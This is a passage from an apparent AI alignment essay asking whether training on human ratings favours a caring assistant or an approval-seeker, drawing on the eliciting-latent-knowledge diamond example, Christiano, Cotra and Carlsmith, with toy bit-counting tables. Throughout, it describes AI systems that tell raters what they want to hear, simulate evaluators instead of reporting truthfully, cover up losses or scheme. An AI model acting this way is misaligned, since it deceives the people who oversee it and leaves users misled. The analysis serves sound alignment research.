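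*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* concludes from such failures that if a hard problem has resisted solution for decades, a simple rule that appears to solve it is probably relying on something superficial that will stop working elsewhere. Helping people well is surely a hard problem, so on this view it would be suspicious if a model found a very simple way to earn high ratings.

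Simplicity bias can do harm even without an obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a network can perform worse on some groups than others, even with balanced data, because those groups' examples are more complex for it to learn. An assistant might similarly learn what is good for people with ordinary budgets and apply a cruder rule to someone with irregular income and debts in two countries.

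*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) proposes an account of when training favours the intended rule over a shortcut. It treats learning as describing the training data in as few bits as possible. Describing the data with a given rule takes L + N × D bits, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and D is the average number of extra bits per example needed to correct the rule's mistakes. If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut but saves a hundredth of a bit per example, it gives the shorter total description after 100,000 examples. More varied data make the shortcut fail more often, so the intended rule needs fewer examples to overtake it. In tests with coloured digits, networks switched from one cue to another in the order this account predicts.

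If care and approval-seeking earn the same scores, D is the same for both and the shorter policy wins, however many ratings there are. But if raters penalise unwelcome news about the rent even occasionally, approval-seeking has a slightly lower D. That advantage grows with every rating, while the difference in L stays fixed, so with enough ratings approval-seeking wins even if it is much longer. Fine-tuning on ratings isn't quite the same as predicting labels, so the formula may not apply exactly, but it suggests that frequent small errors by raters could easily outweigh a preference for simplicity.

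The account also predicts that a large amount of data can do harm. In the tests, each digit carried a small watermark identifying its source, and the link between colour and answer varied by source. A rule that used the source could predict slightly better than one that used only the digit's shape. Such a rule takes many bits to describe, but with enough examples its better predictions save more bits than that. The counterpart in an assistant would be an approval-seeker that tells its raters apart.

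### How much support the Selection premise has

Carlsmith finds another argument for Selection more compelling than these experiments. It resembles Belrose and Pope's remark about the murder plot. A policy that uses fewer weights leaves more of them free to help raise the score, so training could favour such policies even if random weights don't. The effect is probably real, but its size depends on how much the extra weights help, and in a very large network freeing a few may hardly affect the score.

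Motives may also differ from what experimenters have tested. A bias towards simplicity helps a network to predict the world partly because many regularities in the world are simple. Carlsmith points out that this explanation applies less readily to goals, because there is no true goal for the network to discover unless there are objective facts about what is good (some form of moral realism). Developers choose training methods that produce networks that predict well, and those methods may well favour simple beliefs without favouring simple motives to the same degree.

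If we ignore the order of learning and look only at the final policies, a weak form of Selection is reasonable. Small networks clearly favour functions that compress well, and gradient descent seems to preserve most of that preference. It would be surprising if large models showed nothing similar. But the evidence doesn't establish that the preference is strong enough to decide between two motives in a model that has already learned about people, especially when one motive earns slightly better ratings or comes in many more versions. The preference is also neutral between the motives, so it would favour approval-seeking if "what the rater will like" turned out to be simpler for the model to act on.

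## Whether predicting the rater costs more than caring

According to the Cost premise, approval-seeking is more complex than care because it also requires a model of the rater. Researchers have studied a very similar comparison in detail, but for honesty rather than care.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond by operating a building full of sensors and machinery. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't follow most of what the machinery does. The AI's central component is a predictor, a network that uses the recent video and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera would show next. People judge some of these predicted videos, the developers train a model to imitate the judgements, and the AI takes whichever actions lead to a predicted video that people would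 like.

A plan could produce a good video by replacing the diamond with a fake or by tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by adding a reporter, a further piece of network that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are sure of the answer, so they have to hope that it also answers honestly in the others.

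Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. The human simulator infers what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever that person would be right. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. The human simulator is roughly analogous to the approval-seeker, except that it produces the appearance of honesty instead of care.

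Better-informed raters catch some reporters that simulate a human viewer, but not all of them. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, exploits an obscure flaw in the camera's software, and labels the result. Someone who only watched the video would miss the trick, so a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer loses points. But a reporter can avoid this penalty by simulating a viewer who checks for every flaw a person could think of, and it will still fail to report tricks that no human understands.

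In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove two general results about the choice between caring and predicting the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI can learn to predict, then any AI that keeps scoring as well as possible when conditions change simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable AIs may still produce a simulator. The second result is compatible with the argument for care, which assumes that training isn't indifferent. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. Whether predicting the evaluator is more complex than caring depends largely on what happens when they don't.

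### Counting the bits

Christiano and colleagues look for a penalty that would make training produce the direct translator even though both reporters score the same. An obvious candidate is a penalty on complexity, which favors the reporter with the shorter description.

At first this seems to favour honesty. To answer as a person would, the human simulator needs all of the person's beliefs about the world, including how thieves, cameras and diamonds affect one another, and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video. The direct translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If the developers ask only about the diamond, the translator needs very few definitions, but the simulator still needs most of the person's beliefs, because what a person believes about the diamond depends on how they interpret everything else on the screen.

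The ranking can reverse because the simulator's complexity depends on how complicated human beliefs are, which a more advanced predictor doesn't change, while the translator's depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from human ones. If the predictor works with solid objects, "the diamond" is easy to define. The definition gets longer if the predictor works with molecules, and longer still with atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues concede that this example isn't particularly realistic and that the definition can't keep getting longer forever, since the physical world has only finite complexity. But they think translation may already be quite complex for existing networks.

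To illustrate the reversal with invented numbers, suppose the human simulator takes 60,000 bits, with 50,000 describing a person's picture of the world and 10,000 describing how to draw conclusions from a video. Suppose also that the direct translator takes 10 bits for each of the predictor's internal variables that is relevant to the question.

| Variables that bear on the question (invented) | Direct translator (invented) | Human simulator (invented) | Shorter reporter |
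|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Direct translator |
| 6,000 | 60,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Neither |
| 20,000 | 200,000 bits | 60,000 bits | Human simulator |

The two reporters are equally complex at 60,000 / 10 = 6,000 variables. A penalty on complexity pushes training towards the honest reporter when there are fewer variables than that, and towards the dishonest one when there are more. In the second case, a stronger penalty pushes training harder towards the dishonest reporter.

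However, a large predictor doesn't always need a long translation. Suppose it records what is at each position in space. The translator can find the diamond by checking each position in turn, and that instruction is about as short for a billion positions as for a thousand. The translation becomes long only if different parts of the predictor need different rules. Christiano and colleagues therefore worry most about messy mismatches, in which a network's workings contain little that a person would recognise as a concept.

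The simulator may also grow beyond 60,000 bits. If people use AI assistants to learn more about the vault, it has to imitate better-informed people. Doubling its size would move the crossing point to 12,000 variables. But there is probably a limit to what people can learn, even with help, and the predictor may model much more than that.

The AI's model also makes the human's model shorter to specify, which moves the crossing point the other way. Christiano's earlier post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021) observes that the two models describe the same world. Once the AI's model is in place, far fewer human models are plausible, because the right one has to predict roughly the same videos as the AI's model in ordinary conditions. If this saved 40,000 of the invented 60,000 bits, the human simulator would become the shorter reporter at 2,000 variables instead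 of 6,000.

Christiano found it very plausible that copying the human would be simpler, even for an AI with no other use for a model of people. He also wrote that the whole argument "feels kind of shaky", because the correspondence between the two models might be simple. Nobody has made the measurements needed to settle this, and invented numbers can't replace them.

### Counting the computation

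Penalising the computation a reporter needs for each answer also seems to favour honesty at first. The human simulator has to reason through a person's beliefs to answer even one question, whereas the direct translator can look the answer up.

The predictor's size is again a problem for the translator. If the predictor has ten trillion variables, answering almost any question may require checking many of them, which is slow even if the work on each is trivial. A short instruction can still take a long time to carry out. Checking a billion positions takes a million times as long as checking a thousand, though the instruction is hardly any longer.

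But the direct translator can also reuse work. To predict the video, the predictor has already done the difficult reasoning about what the thief will do and whether the lock will hold. The translator starts from those results, while the human simulator has to start again from the video and reason in human terms. A more powerful predictor will have done more of this work, so the translator's advantage could grow with the predictor's power.

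Whether this advantage is large enough depends on the training examples. If people can answer the questions at a glance, the simulator's reasoning takes little computation, however large the predictor becomes. Harder questions help only if a person would need long reasoning to answer them and the predictor has already worked out the answers in order to predict the video. An encrypted message wouldn't help either reporter, because the predictor probably couldn't read it any more than a human could. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever choice of examples would meet both conditions, and they considered this approach much more hopeful than their earlier ideas.

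They also suggest penalising reporters for using results that the predictor reaches late in its calculations. The human simulator seems to need the finished video, which comes last. But a person's belief can be settled before the facts are. For example, a thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and then steal it only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, the owner's belief is certain, but the diamond's fate isn't. A reporter that stops as soon as it knows that the diamond is safe, or that the owner will think so, finishes sooner than one that waits to learn what happens to the diamond, and so is penalised less.

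In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report on the diamond, offered prizes for better ideas and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* pairs each family of proposals with a case that might defeat it. Some entrants, for instance, proposed comparing the reporter with a model known to predict people, and rejecting the reporter if the two looked alike. The counterexample is that training could produce a scrambled human simulator that doesn't look like the known model. If simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, even the scrambled simulator is still simpler and faster than the honest reporter.

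Several of the counterexamples assume that predicting the rater is easier than telling the truth, which the center's method allows. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe one plausible situation where it would fail, however unlikely that situation is. Their work therefore gives good reason to believe that predicting the rater can be easier than telling the truth, but they don't estimate how often it is, so honesty could still usually be easier.

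### Whether pretence contains the real thing

A natural defence of the Cost premise is that any bad reporter must contain the good one plus something more. A reporter does well in training because its answers match the facts, so some part of it must track them. The good reporter simply states those facts, so a bad one is longer because it adds a step, such as checking whether anyone would notice a lie.

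This is true of some bad reporters. One that looks up where the diamond is and then chooses whether to report it contains the direct translator. A schemer that works out what would help and then consults its own plans has a similar structure. But the human simulator never looks up where the diamond is. It infers an answer from the video as a person would, and it is right in training because the person is right. It would need the predictor's information about the diamond only if it couldn't predict the person's answer without that information.

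So even flawless ratings don't guarantee that pretending to care involves actually caring. This is a more serious problem for the Cost premise than the hurried rater, who lets an approval-seeker skip the note about the rent. Suppose a careful rater checks every budget against a list that includes whether the assistant mentioned changes in regular payments. An approval-seeker that has learned the list will report the rent increase every time. It has to find the increase, as a caring assistant does, but it doesn't need to represent what the family could lose.

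### From honesty to care

If the parallel holds, the assistant's world model corresponds to the predictor. Care resembles direct translation because it depends on the world model's information about how an action will affect the person, while approval-seeking resembles human simulation because it depends on how a rater will judge the answer.

For the household budget, the assistant has little to translate. It needs to get from "the monthly columns use the old rent" to "the family will have $3,000 less than they think", and both are already in ordinary human terms. If the assistant had to learn about its rater from scratch, caring would very likely be simpler than predicting the rater.

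Suppose someone with a long illness asks an assistant which of two treatments to choose. The assistant might predict how each would turn out using thousands of patterns in medical data that have no names in any human language. To benefit the patient, it has to connect those patterns with things the patient values, such as being able to work or to sleep without pain. Predicting the rater's approval could be much easier, because a doctor who rates the answer will look for a recognised treatment, the usual warnings and a considerate tone. The Cost premise is therefore weakest where the assistant knows far more than its raters, which is also where people would most need to rely on its motives.

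This conclusion assumes that the assistant's concepts are very different from ours. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that large language models might reason mostly in human concepts, but that at least some of their reasoning might be quite alien and have no short explanation. Garriga-Alonso thinks pretraining leaves a well-specified concept of good in the model, which would mean that this concept, at least, has a short translation into ours.

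The parallel is also weak because reporting where a diamond is requires only a connection between what the AI knows and what it tells people. Care requires a connection between what the AI knows about someone's good and what it chooses to do, and a system can know what is good for someone without acting on it. An approval-seeker needs a similar connection between predicted approval and action. The two connections might add about the same complexity and cancel out, but the diamond case can't establish that, because its reporters choose only answers.

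A person's good is also much vaguer than the location of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to straightforward questions with unambiguous answers. Approval looks easier to specify, because a rating is a definite event recorded as a number, whereas reasonable people disagree about what is good for someone. But care doesn't require a perfect account of what is good for people. Most people who care about their friends manage with a rough one. A model could do the same with the ordinary notion found throughout its training text, and would then need a much shorter translation.

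The essay *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* makes a different objection, that people misread the human simulator as an AI that wants to look good. The simulator has the wrong structure, because it does its own reasoning from the video instead of consulting the predictor, but it may be trying to answer correctly. The essay argues that "just figure out the answer" is a simpler goal than "predict what humans think", because the AI has to learn to reason about the question either way, and predicting people adds a step. It accepts that this changes if the training answers contain human biases, because an AI that notices them has a reason to predict people instead.

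This helps the optimist, because the dispute about care is about motives. An assistant that really tries to help, but understands people's good only as well as its raters do, still counts as caring. It might choose the wrong treatment for the patient, but only by mistake. The distinction only partly defends the Cost premise, though, because once an assistant understands more than its raters, it has to use either its own view of what would help or its prediction of theirs, and the length of the translation matters again.

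### Which policy training finds more easily

Christiano had already described the choice in terms of motives in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021). The intended policy answers questions honestly, to the best of the AI's ability. The instrumental policy games the loss function, the formula that training uses to measure errors, and answers honestly only as long as that keeps the measured error low. Christiano often has in mind models that want a good score for its own sake rather than as a way to gain influence, so the instrumental policy closely resembles the approval-seeker. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected sufficiently capable models to learn the intended policy.

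In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, also from 2021, he gives illustrative numbers for the opposite result. Both policies share a world model of a trillion bits. The intended policy needs another 10,000 bits, mostly for rules that connect the world model to natural language, while the instrumental policy needs only 1,000, because a world model that good already covers the people who write the training answers. This almost eliminates the large fixed complexity that favored the honest reporter in the vault example.

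Christiano also sketches a way to remove the disadvantage. Training would first specify both ways of answering, which takes 11,000 bits, and leave open most of what the model believes about people. It would then fill in those beliefs, but only in ways that make the predicted human answers agree with the honest ones on a set of reliable examples. If only one in 2^10,000 possible models of people would agree by chance, requiring agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total comes to a trillion plus 1,000 bits. So even if everything worked, the plan would only match the total for the instrumental policy, and he thought it fairly unlikely that its specifics would hold up.

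In Cotra's 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin asks why the saint wouldn't be the simplest model that does well. Cotra answers that this isn't obvious for neural networks, but the remark about simplicity that follows is about schemers. Cotra's case that training may easily find an approval-seeker relies more on what raters reward than on simplicity.

In the story about a child who inherits a company, an honest manager admits to a bad quarter and a sycophant covers one up, so the child may conclude that the sycophant is better at making money. Wiblin adds that running a successful business is very hard, so training might more easily produce a mind that fools the owner than one that earns the profit, and Cotra agrees. Training could then find an approval-seeker more easily than a caring AI, even if their goals took equally many bits to specify, because the approval-seeker can succeed without learning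 to do the job.

The same reasoning favours care when the job is easy, such as checking a budget rather than running a company, or when the rater is hard to fool. Cotra also suggests rating an AI's proposals and its reasons for them instead of the apparent results, and rewarding a second model for pointing out flaws. A rater would be more likely to reject a proposal to set up a fake bank account than to see through the healthy balance the account would show. Such measures make approval-seeking harder without making care harder, though Cotra expects them to rule out some good plans that people can't understand.

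It is less clear how much raters' occasional mistakes matter. According to Cotra, some people expect even one wrongly rewarded answer in 10,000 to favour a model that exploits such errors. Others compare training to bringing up a child who sometimes gets away with taking sweets but mostly learns that sneaking around doesn't work. Cotra points out that the errors will be systematic. Raters will catch a program that copies the answers to its tests, but miss accounts the model has subtly falsified. A model might learn some general dislike of deception from this, along with a preference for the kinds that raters miss.

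Cotra proposes an experiment that would help settle this question. A model starts out less capable than its raters and later overtakes them, while the experimenters vary how often the raters make mistakes, from never to 1% of the time. They check whether the model still behaves well once it could get away with behaving badly. In 2023 Cotra knew of little work of this kind.

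## What changes when the model already knows its raters

Developers build assistants from pretrained networks, which have already learned a great deal about people and how they judge things. Without that knowledge, an assistant would need many extra bits to learn about its raters and seek their approval. The fair comparison is therefore between the bits that care and approval-seeking would each add to a pretrained network.

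### Counting only the extra bits

A policy's conditional description length is the number of bits it takes to specify the policy to someone who already has the model's knowledge. If a friend owns the right cookbook, "page 212" is a complete recipe for fish pie, while anyone else needs the full list of ingredients and steps. In symbols:

L(W, P) = L(W) + L(P | W)

Here W is the world model, P is a policy, and L(P | W) is the description length of P given W. L(W) is the same for every policy that shares the world model, so only L(P | W) affects which policy is shorter.

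Suppose, with invented numbers, that knowing what helps people takes 80,000 bits, predicting raters takes 50,000, and connecting either kind of knowledge to the assistant's choices takes 50. In a network that starts with neither kind of knowledge, care takes 80,050 bits. An approval-seeker that also has to know what would help takes 130,050, so care is 50,000 bits shorter. In a network that already has both kinds of knowledge, each policy takes 50 more bits, so care has no advantage.

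A caring assistant also has a rater model, so the model shouldn't be counted only against the approval-seeker. The caring assistant uses the same knowledge to draft a tactful email or guess which part of a proposal a client will dislike. Training that removed this knowledge would make the assistant worse at its job.

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano gives illustrative figures of 10,000 bits for answering honestly and 1,000 bits for predicting the raters' answers. Both figures are conditional lengths of this kind.

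Even after pretraining, an approval-seeking model needs time to predict the rater's reaction to every answer. But a caring assistant needs time to work out what would help, so care is clearly faster only where the approval-seeker has to work out both what would help and how the rater will react.

### How well language models predict raters

Ordinary training already relies on language models to predict ratings, because developers usually make preference models, also called reward models, by fine-tuning a language model. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) explains that language models bring the understanding of meaning this task requires. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), reward models have performed competitively even when researchers froze the language model's internal representations and trained only the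 step that turns them into a score. Those representations must already have held most of the information needed to predict ratings, though some of it may have come from earlier fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

Acting on that information may be harder than scoring answers with it. A developer can also use the probability a language model gives an answer as that answer's score. The same paper finds that these implicit reward models often generalise worse than reward models with a separate scoring part, because they rely more on superficial features of the wording. An approval-seeker has to connect what it knows about raters to the words it produces, so its link might take more bits than the success of reward models suggests, and the same could be true of care.

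Language models can also judge answers without training on the ratings in question, and they often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a model and human annotators judged whether responses broke particular rules. The model agreed with the annotators in 86.7% of comparisons, and the annotators agreed with each other in 88.9%. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and two graduate students rated 100 responses on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 gave the same rating as one student 80% of the time and as the other 62% of the time, while the students matched each other 56% of the time. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compares human and language model scores for 5,990 online comments on qualities such as insult and dehumanisation. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of about 0.92, where 1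 would mean both ranked the comments identically.

Agreement is much weaker on subtler questions. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), a model judge did best where people agreed most. Five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the items. On those, the judge scored 0.93 with binary labels but only 0.63 with graded ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares human and model ratings of AI behaviour in 300 samples. The correlation was 0.60 for how guarded the behaviour was but only 0.14 for how deferential it was. Averaging over many samples from each AI raised the correlation.

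These figures are weak evidence about motives, because a judge can agree with careful raters just by knowing what a good answer looks like. Care and approval-seeking lead to different answers only where raters prefer a worse one. A model can exploit those cases only if it can predict both the raters' mistakes and their sound judgements.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used a data set in which two groups had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the average ratings of three experts, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Making the judge 64 times larger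 raised its average correlation with the experts from 0.13 to 0.55 but left its correlation with the crowdworkers close to zero.

Narayanan asked the judge to rate the summaries, not to guess the crowdworkers' ratings, so a model trained on those ratings might still learn to predict them. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model that understands quality also understands its raters. If developers trained an assistant on those ratings, an approval-seeker would probably have to learn a good deal about the crowdworkers during fine-tuning, and those extra bits would support the case that care is simpler. The ratings would also be a poor guide to care, because they depended noticeably on which article a summary covered and hardly at all on which system wrote it.

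A request contains clues about its writer, such as their spelling, their worries and how much they seem to know. Pretraining rewards a network for picking up such clues, because a retired accountant and a first-year student would finish the same paragraph differently. An assistant could in principle use them to guess whether the writer would notice the old rent in the budget, although the writer is often not the person who rates the answer.

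### Five ways to end up pleasing the rater

In 2021 Christiano and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecasting researcher, debated how a model would come to use such knowledge. Their exchange is in the comments on Christiano's post *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, which proposed an experiment with a language model that reads both French and English. Researchers who speak only English would train it to answer questions about the grammar and vocabulary of French sentences, using books to check the answers. They would then ask it about the sentences' tone, which they couldn't check, and have French speakers find out whether it had answered honestly.

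Christiano also predicted in his post that simple forms of "tell the humans what they want to hear" would appear much earlier than scheming, because a model can have that motive without long-term planning or any understanding of how training works. Kokotajlo was less sure, because a model might more easily pick up a general habit of doing things it has read are useful for almost any goal, and then work out that telling people what they want to hear is one of them. Christiano was willing to bet "(very) strongly" against this.

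Kokotajlo imagined that the training text included a step-by-step guide for dummies to being a successful language model. For a model that had read it many times, "follow the guide" might be a more natural rule than "try to win at training". Christiano replied by distinguishing between five policies.

| Policy | What the model does | What it has to work out before it predicts raters |
|---|---|---|
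| A | Reports its beliefs honestly | Nothing, since its answers don't depend on such predictions |
| B | Predicts ratings using what it knows about people, and acts on the predictions | Nothing |
| C | Tries to get the best result in training | That this means doing B |
| D | Does what people describe as useful for almost any goal | That this means doing C, and so B |
| E | Pursues some long-term outcome, such as making paperclips | That this means doing D, then C, then B |

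B is the simplest form of the approval-seeker. Christiano thought the most confusing point was that such a model needn't think about training at all. It has a predictor that training has tuned to match the ratings, and it chooses whatever the predictor scores highly. That predictor would "overlap substantially" with the ones the model already uses to predict people in other settings. Choosing actions this way also seemed fairly simple to him. It would be simpler still if the model only had to imitate people's answers, since a language model already does that.

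C, D and E also need a predictor of people, plus some reasoning to arrive at using it. Christiano thought the step from C to B was quite hard for the language models of 2021, and said he would change his mind considerably if he saw them do anything like it. This part of the argument is out of date, because today's models can easily reason from "I want a good score" to "what does the grader want?" Christiano expected C and D to eventually become about as likely as B, and E to overtake them.

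The comparison between A and B bears most directly on care. Christiano wasn't sure which was more likely and thought it might depend on what exactly B requires. He did agree that honesty would eventually lose to all four alternatives, which was why he worked on the problem. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he gives a reason to expect honesty to lose. A model that already predicts people for its other tasks can reuse that ability to get a good score, but it may have to build something new to put its own thoughts into words.

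### Care needs only a link too

The optimist can reply that care reuses existing knowledge too. The text that teaches a network how people judge answers also teaches it what harms and helps them, and what honesty is. It includes letters of complaint, medical advice, novels about betrayal and forum posts from people who wish they had been warned about high rent. The network therefore doesn't need to build a concept of people's good during fine-tuning. Care, like approval-seeking, needs only a link from an existing concept to action.

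That link is short only if the concept is easy to find, and the vault example showed that it may be hard to find. *Alignment By Default* is more hopeful about real networks. In some, a single neuron or a simple pattern of activity corresponds to "tree", probably because the concept summarizes the information about a tree that is relevant to things far away from it. The essay gives about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction will represent human values in a similarly simple way.

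Carlsmith has estimated how many parameters a model might save by having a scheming goal rather than a goal such as following instructions honestly. His estimates are useful here too, because if every goal needs between zero and some maximum number of parameters, the difference between any two goals can't exceed that maximum.

One estimate counts all the parameters needed to represent a concept. Carlsmith assumes a model with a trillion parameters, of which at most 1%, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. Carlsmith considers this quite conservative and notes that a large dictionary has about 500,000 words. But the division only limits the average, and honesty or wellbeing could need more than that.

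But as Carlsmith points out, no one thinks a schemer could do without concepts such as honesty and reward. All the candidate models would have them, so the relevant comparison is how much complexity a model adds by turning a concept it already has into a goal. He thinks it very plausible that this addition is extremely small, because training may be able to reuse the parameters that represent the concept. For example, the Japanese aesthetic idea of wabi-sabi, an appreciation of things that are imperfect and don't last, may be harder to learn than the idea of pleasure, but he doubts that someone who has learned both needs much more brain to pursue one than the other.

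Carlsmith's other estimate covers only this extra complexity. He imagines a model with 2^50 concepts (about a million billion), any of which could become its goal. Giving each concept a different string of 50 ones and zeros would make 50 bits enough to pick out any of them. If the model's own way of picking out concepts is about as efficient, and the goal in question takes an average number of bits, the simplest possible goal takes at most 50 fewer. At one parameter per bit, that difference is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model. The assumed number of concepts is generous, since it gives such a model more than a thousand for every parameter. With about a million concepts, 20 bits would be enough.

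These figures depend on picturing the model as a database in which each concept has an address, and Carlsmith warns against relying on that picture much. If "pleasure" were at address 15 and "wabi-sabi" at address 125,355, the first address would take 4 bits and the second 17. Nobody knows whether "what this rater will like" has a shorter address than "what would help this person", or whether networks contain anything like addresses. Carlsmith also suggests that concepts which matter a lot during training may be easier to turn into goals. When people rate an assistant for helpfulness, both helping the person and pleasing the rater could be such concepts.

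### Whether predicting people can serve care

Knowing people well might even make care easier to produce. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, suggests that people care about each other by simulating what others want and valuing their getting it. For example, Sotala isn't interested in ball-jointed dolls but enjoys the thought of a friend who collects them finding a new one.

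On this view, people already run such simulations for other purposes. For example, two people carrying a table across a room usually know without speaking who should take which end. Care only adds a component that makes the simulated person's wishes matter for their own sake. An AI that can work out what people want from it would already have most of what care requires, so making AI more capable would also help make it kind.

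Sotala's own examples also show how someone can simulate another person without caring about them. If a despot and a servant are carrying the table, the servant takes the end that has further to go. A servant who hates the despot still has to predict the despot's wishes accurately to avoid punishment, much as an approval-seeker has to predict its rater's.

An assistant could likewise use one model of a person in two ways. From its model of the person whose budget it is, it might predict that they will like a short, reassuring answer today, and that they will be dismayed in December to find they have $3,000 less than they planned for. An approval-seeker would act on the predicted reaction to the answer, while a caring assistant would act on what the person would want if they knew about the rent. Both would use the same model, so having a detailed model of raters is not evidence against care.

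A commenter on *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* objects that the difficult part is the extra component that would make an AI value what it understands. A capable AI will also understand what people mean by "not killing everyone", and one could just as easily say that it needs only a small addition to value that. The commenter asks what the addition is, how it works, and whether it would keep working in unfamiliar situations. Sotala answers that the right combination of network and rewards might produce it naturally, as training on text produced a surprisingly good command of language, but admits to not knowing what that combination is. Another commenter worries that a powerful AI with a slightly wrong version of niceness might change people's preferences, or stop those preferences from changing.

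These are good objections to the idea that care will come easily, but approval-seeking needs an extra component too. A network that can predict high ratings doesn't pursue them until something connects the predictions to its choices. Sotala's hypothesis gives no reason to think that this connection takes more bits than the one care needs, so it supports a tie more than a win for care.

### How many ratings it takes to overturn an advantage

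Even if the caring policy keeps some advantage in length, ratings can overturn it, and a simple model gives an idea of how quickly. It treats each policy as a prediction of which of two answers a rater will choose. The caring policy predicts the more beneficial answer, and the approval-seeking policy predicts whichever answer the rater model does. Each policy is assumed to assign probability 0.9 to its predicted choice.

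When both policies make the same prediction, the rater's choice favours neither. Their predictions differ when the rater predictably prefers the less beneficial answer, such as the smooth budget summary that leaves out the rent. The approval-seeking policy gives that choice a probability of 0.9, and the caring policy gives it 0.1. If the rater makes that choice, it is nine times as likely under approval-seeking, which favours approval-seeking by log2(9), or about 3.17 bits. Dividing care's advantage in bits by 3.17 gives the number of such choices needed to cancel it.

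The table assumes that 1% of all comparisons are of this kind. It also counts each of the million parameters in Carlsmith's larger estimate as one bit, which is a toy assumption because a parameter is a number and can carry more or less than one bit of information.

| Care's advantage | Comparisons where the rater predictably prefers the worse answer | All comparisons, if 1% are of this kind |
|---|---|---|
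| 50 bits (Carlsmith's estimate for picking out a goal) | About 16 | About 1,600 |
| 10,000 bits (invented, for raters with unfamiliar habits) | About 3,150 | About 315,000 |
| 1,000,000 bits (Carlsmith's estimate for a whole concept) | About 315,000 | About 31.5 million |

Any serious developer would pass 1,600 comparisons very early. 31.5 million is a huge number for human raters, though AI judges could produce that many. The 50-bit row is more relevant if pretraining has already supplied the concepts, as both sides of the argument about links assume.

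The calculation is slightly too favourable to approval-seeking, because it assumes that the rater always does what the rater model predicts. If the rater does so only nine times in ten, the average gain is 0.8 × 3.17, or about 2.54 bits, and an advantage of 50 bits lasts for about 20 comparisons instead of 16. If raters were less predictable, so that both policies expected a match only 70% of the time and were right, the average gain would be about half a bit and the 50 bits would last for about 100 comparisons. The model judge's score of 0.93 was on binary labels where five people had all agreed, so 0.9 is probably too high for contested questions.

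Gradient descent doesn't add up bits in this way either, and reinforcement learning can respond strongly to a few large differences in score. But the toy model shows an asymmetry that is likely to hold in more realistic models. If approval-seeking is shorter to specify than care, as in Christiano's illustration, more ratings of the same kind won't reverse its advantage, because an accurate model of the raters fits the ratings at least as well as care does. If care is shorter, the raters' predictable mistakes will eventually outweigh its advantage unless developers correct or ignore them. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, Christiano writes that this happens to honesty "no matter how good our inductive bias is".

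Once a model knows its raters, simplicity is close to a tie-breaker. It could still decide the outcome if raters almost never preferred the worse answer in predictable ways. Otherwise the outcome depends mainly on the ratings and on small biases, such as which concept is easier to connect to action or which one the network learned to act on first.

Random mistakes are much less harmful than predictable ones. If raters sometimes choose the worse answer for no reason that a model could learn, the approval-seeker can't predict those choices any better than the caring model can. *Alignment By Default* relies partly on this for its hopeful scenario, in which ratings are good enough to lead training to the network's existing concept of human values, but too noisy for the network to discover that it could do better by modelling how people produced them. The essay gives this a 10–20% chance of working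 if the network has a simple representation of values, and warns that ratings with the right amount of noise "may not even exist".

Christiano's alternative is to correct some of the raters' mistakes. Developers would collect most answers from ordinary raters, then use a slower process, with records from many sources and help from AI, to find cases where those raters were wrong. A model that predicted ordinary raters would get the corrected cases wrong. It could predict the slower process instead, but Christiano hopes this would take more bits, partly because an AI can't easily simulate another AI as large as itself. Pretraining text also contains little about such a process. In his illustration, predicting the slower process takes 2,000 bits instead of 1,000.

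By the arithmetic above, another 1,000 bits of advantage would last for only about 315 comparisons in which the slower process predictably preferred the worse answer. Making such comparisons rarer would help more. If their share of all comparisons fell from 1% to 0.01%, an advantage of 50 bits would last for about 158,000 comparisons instead of 1,600.

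## Whether a hidden goal is simpler than care

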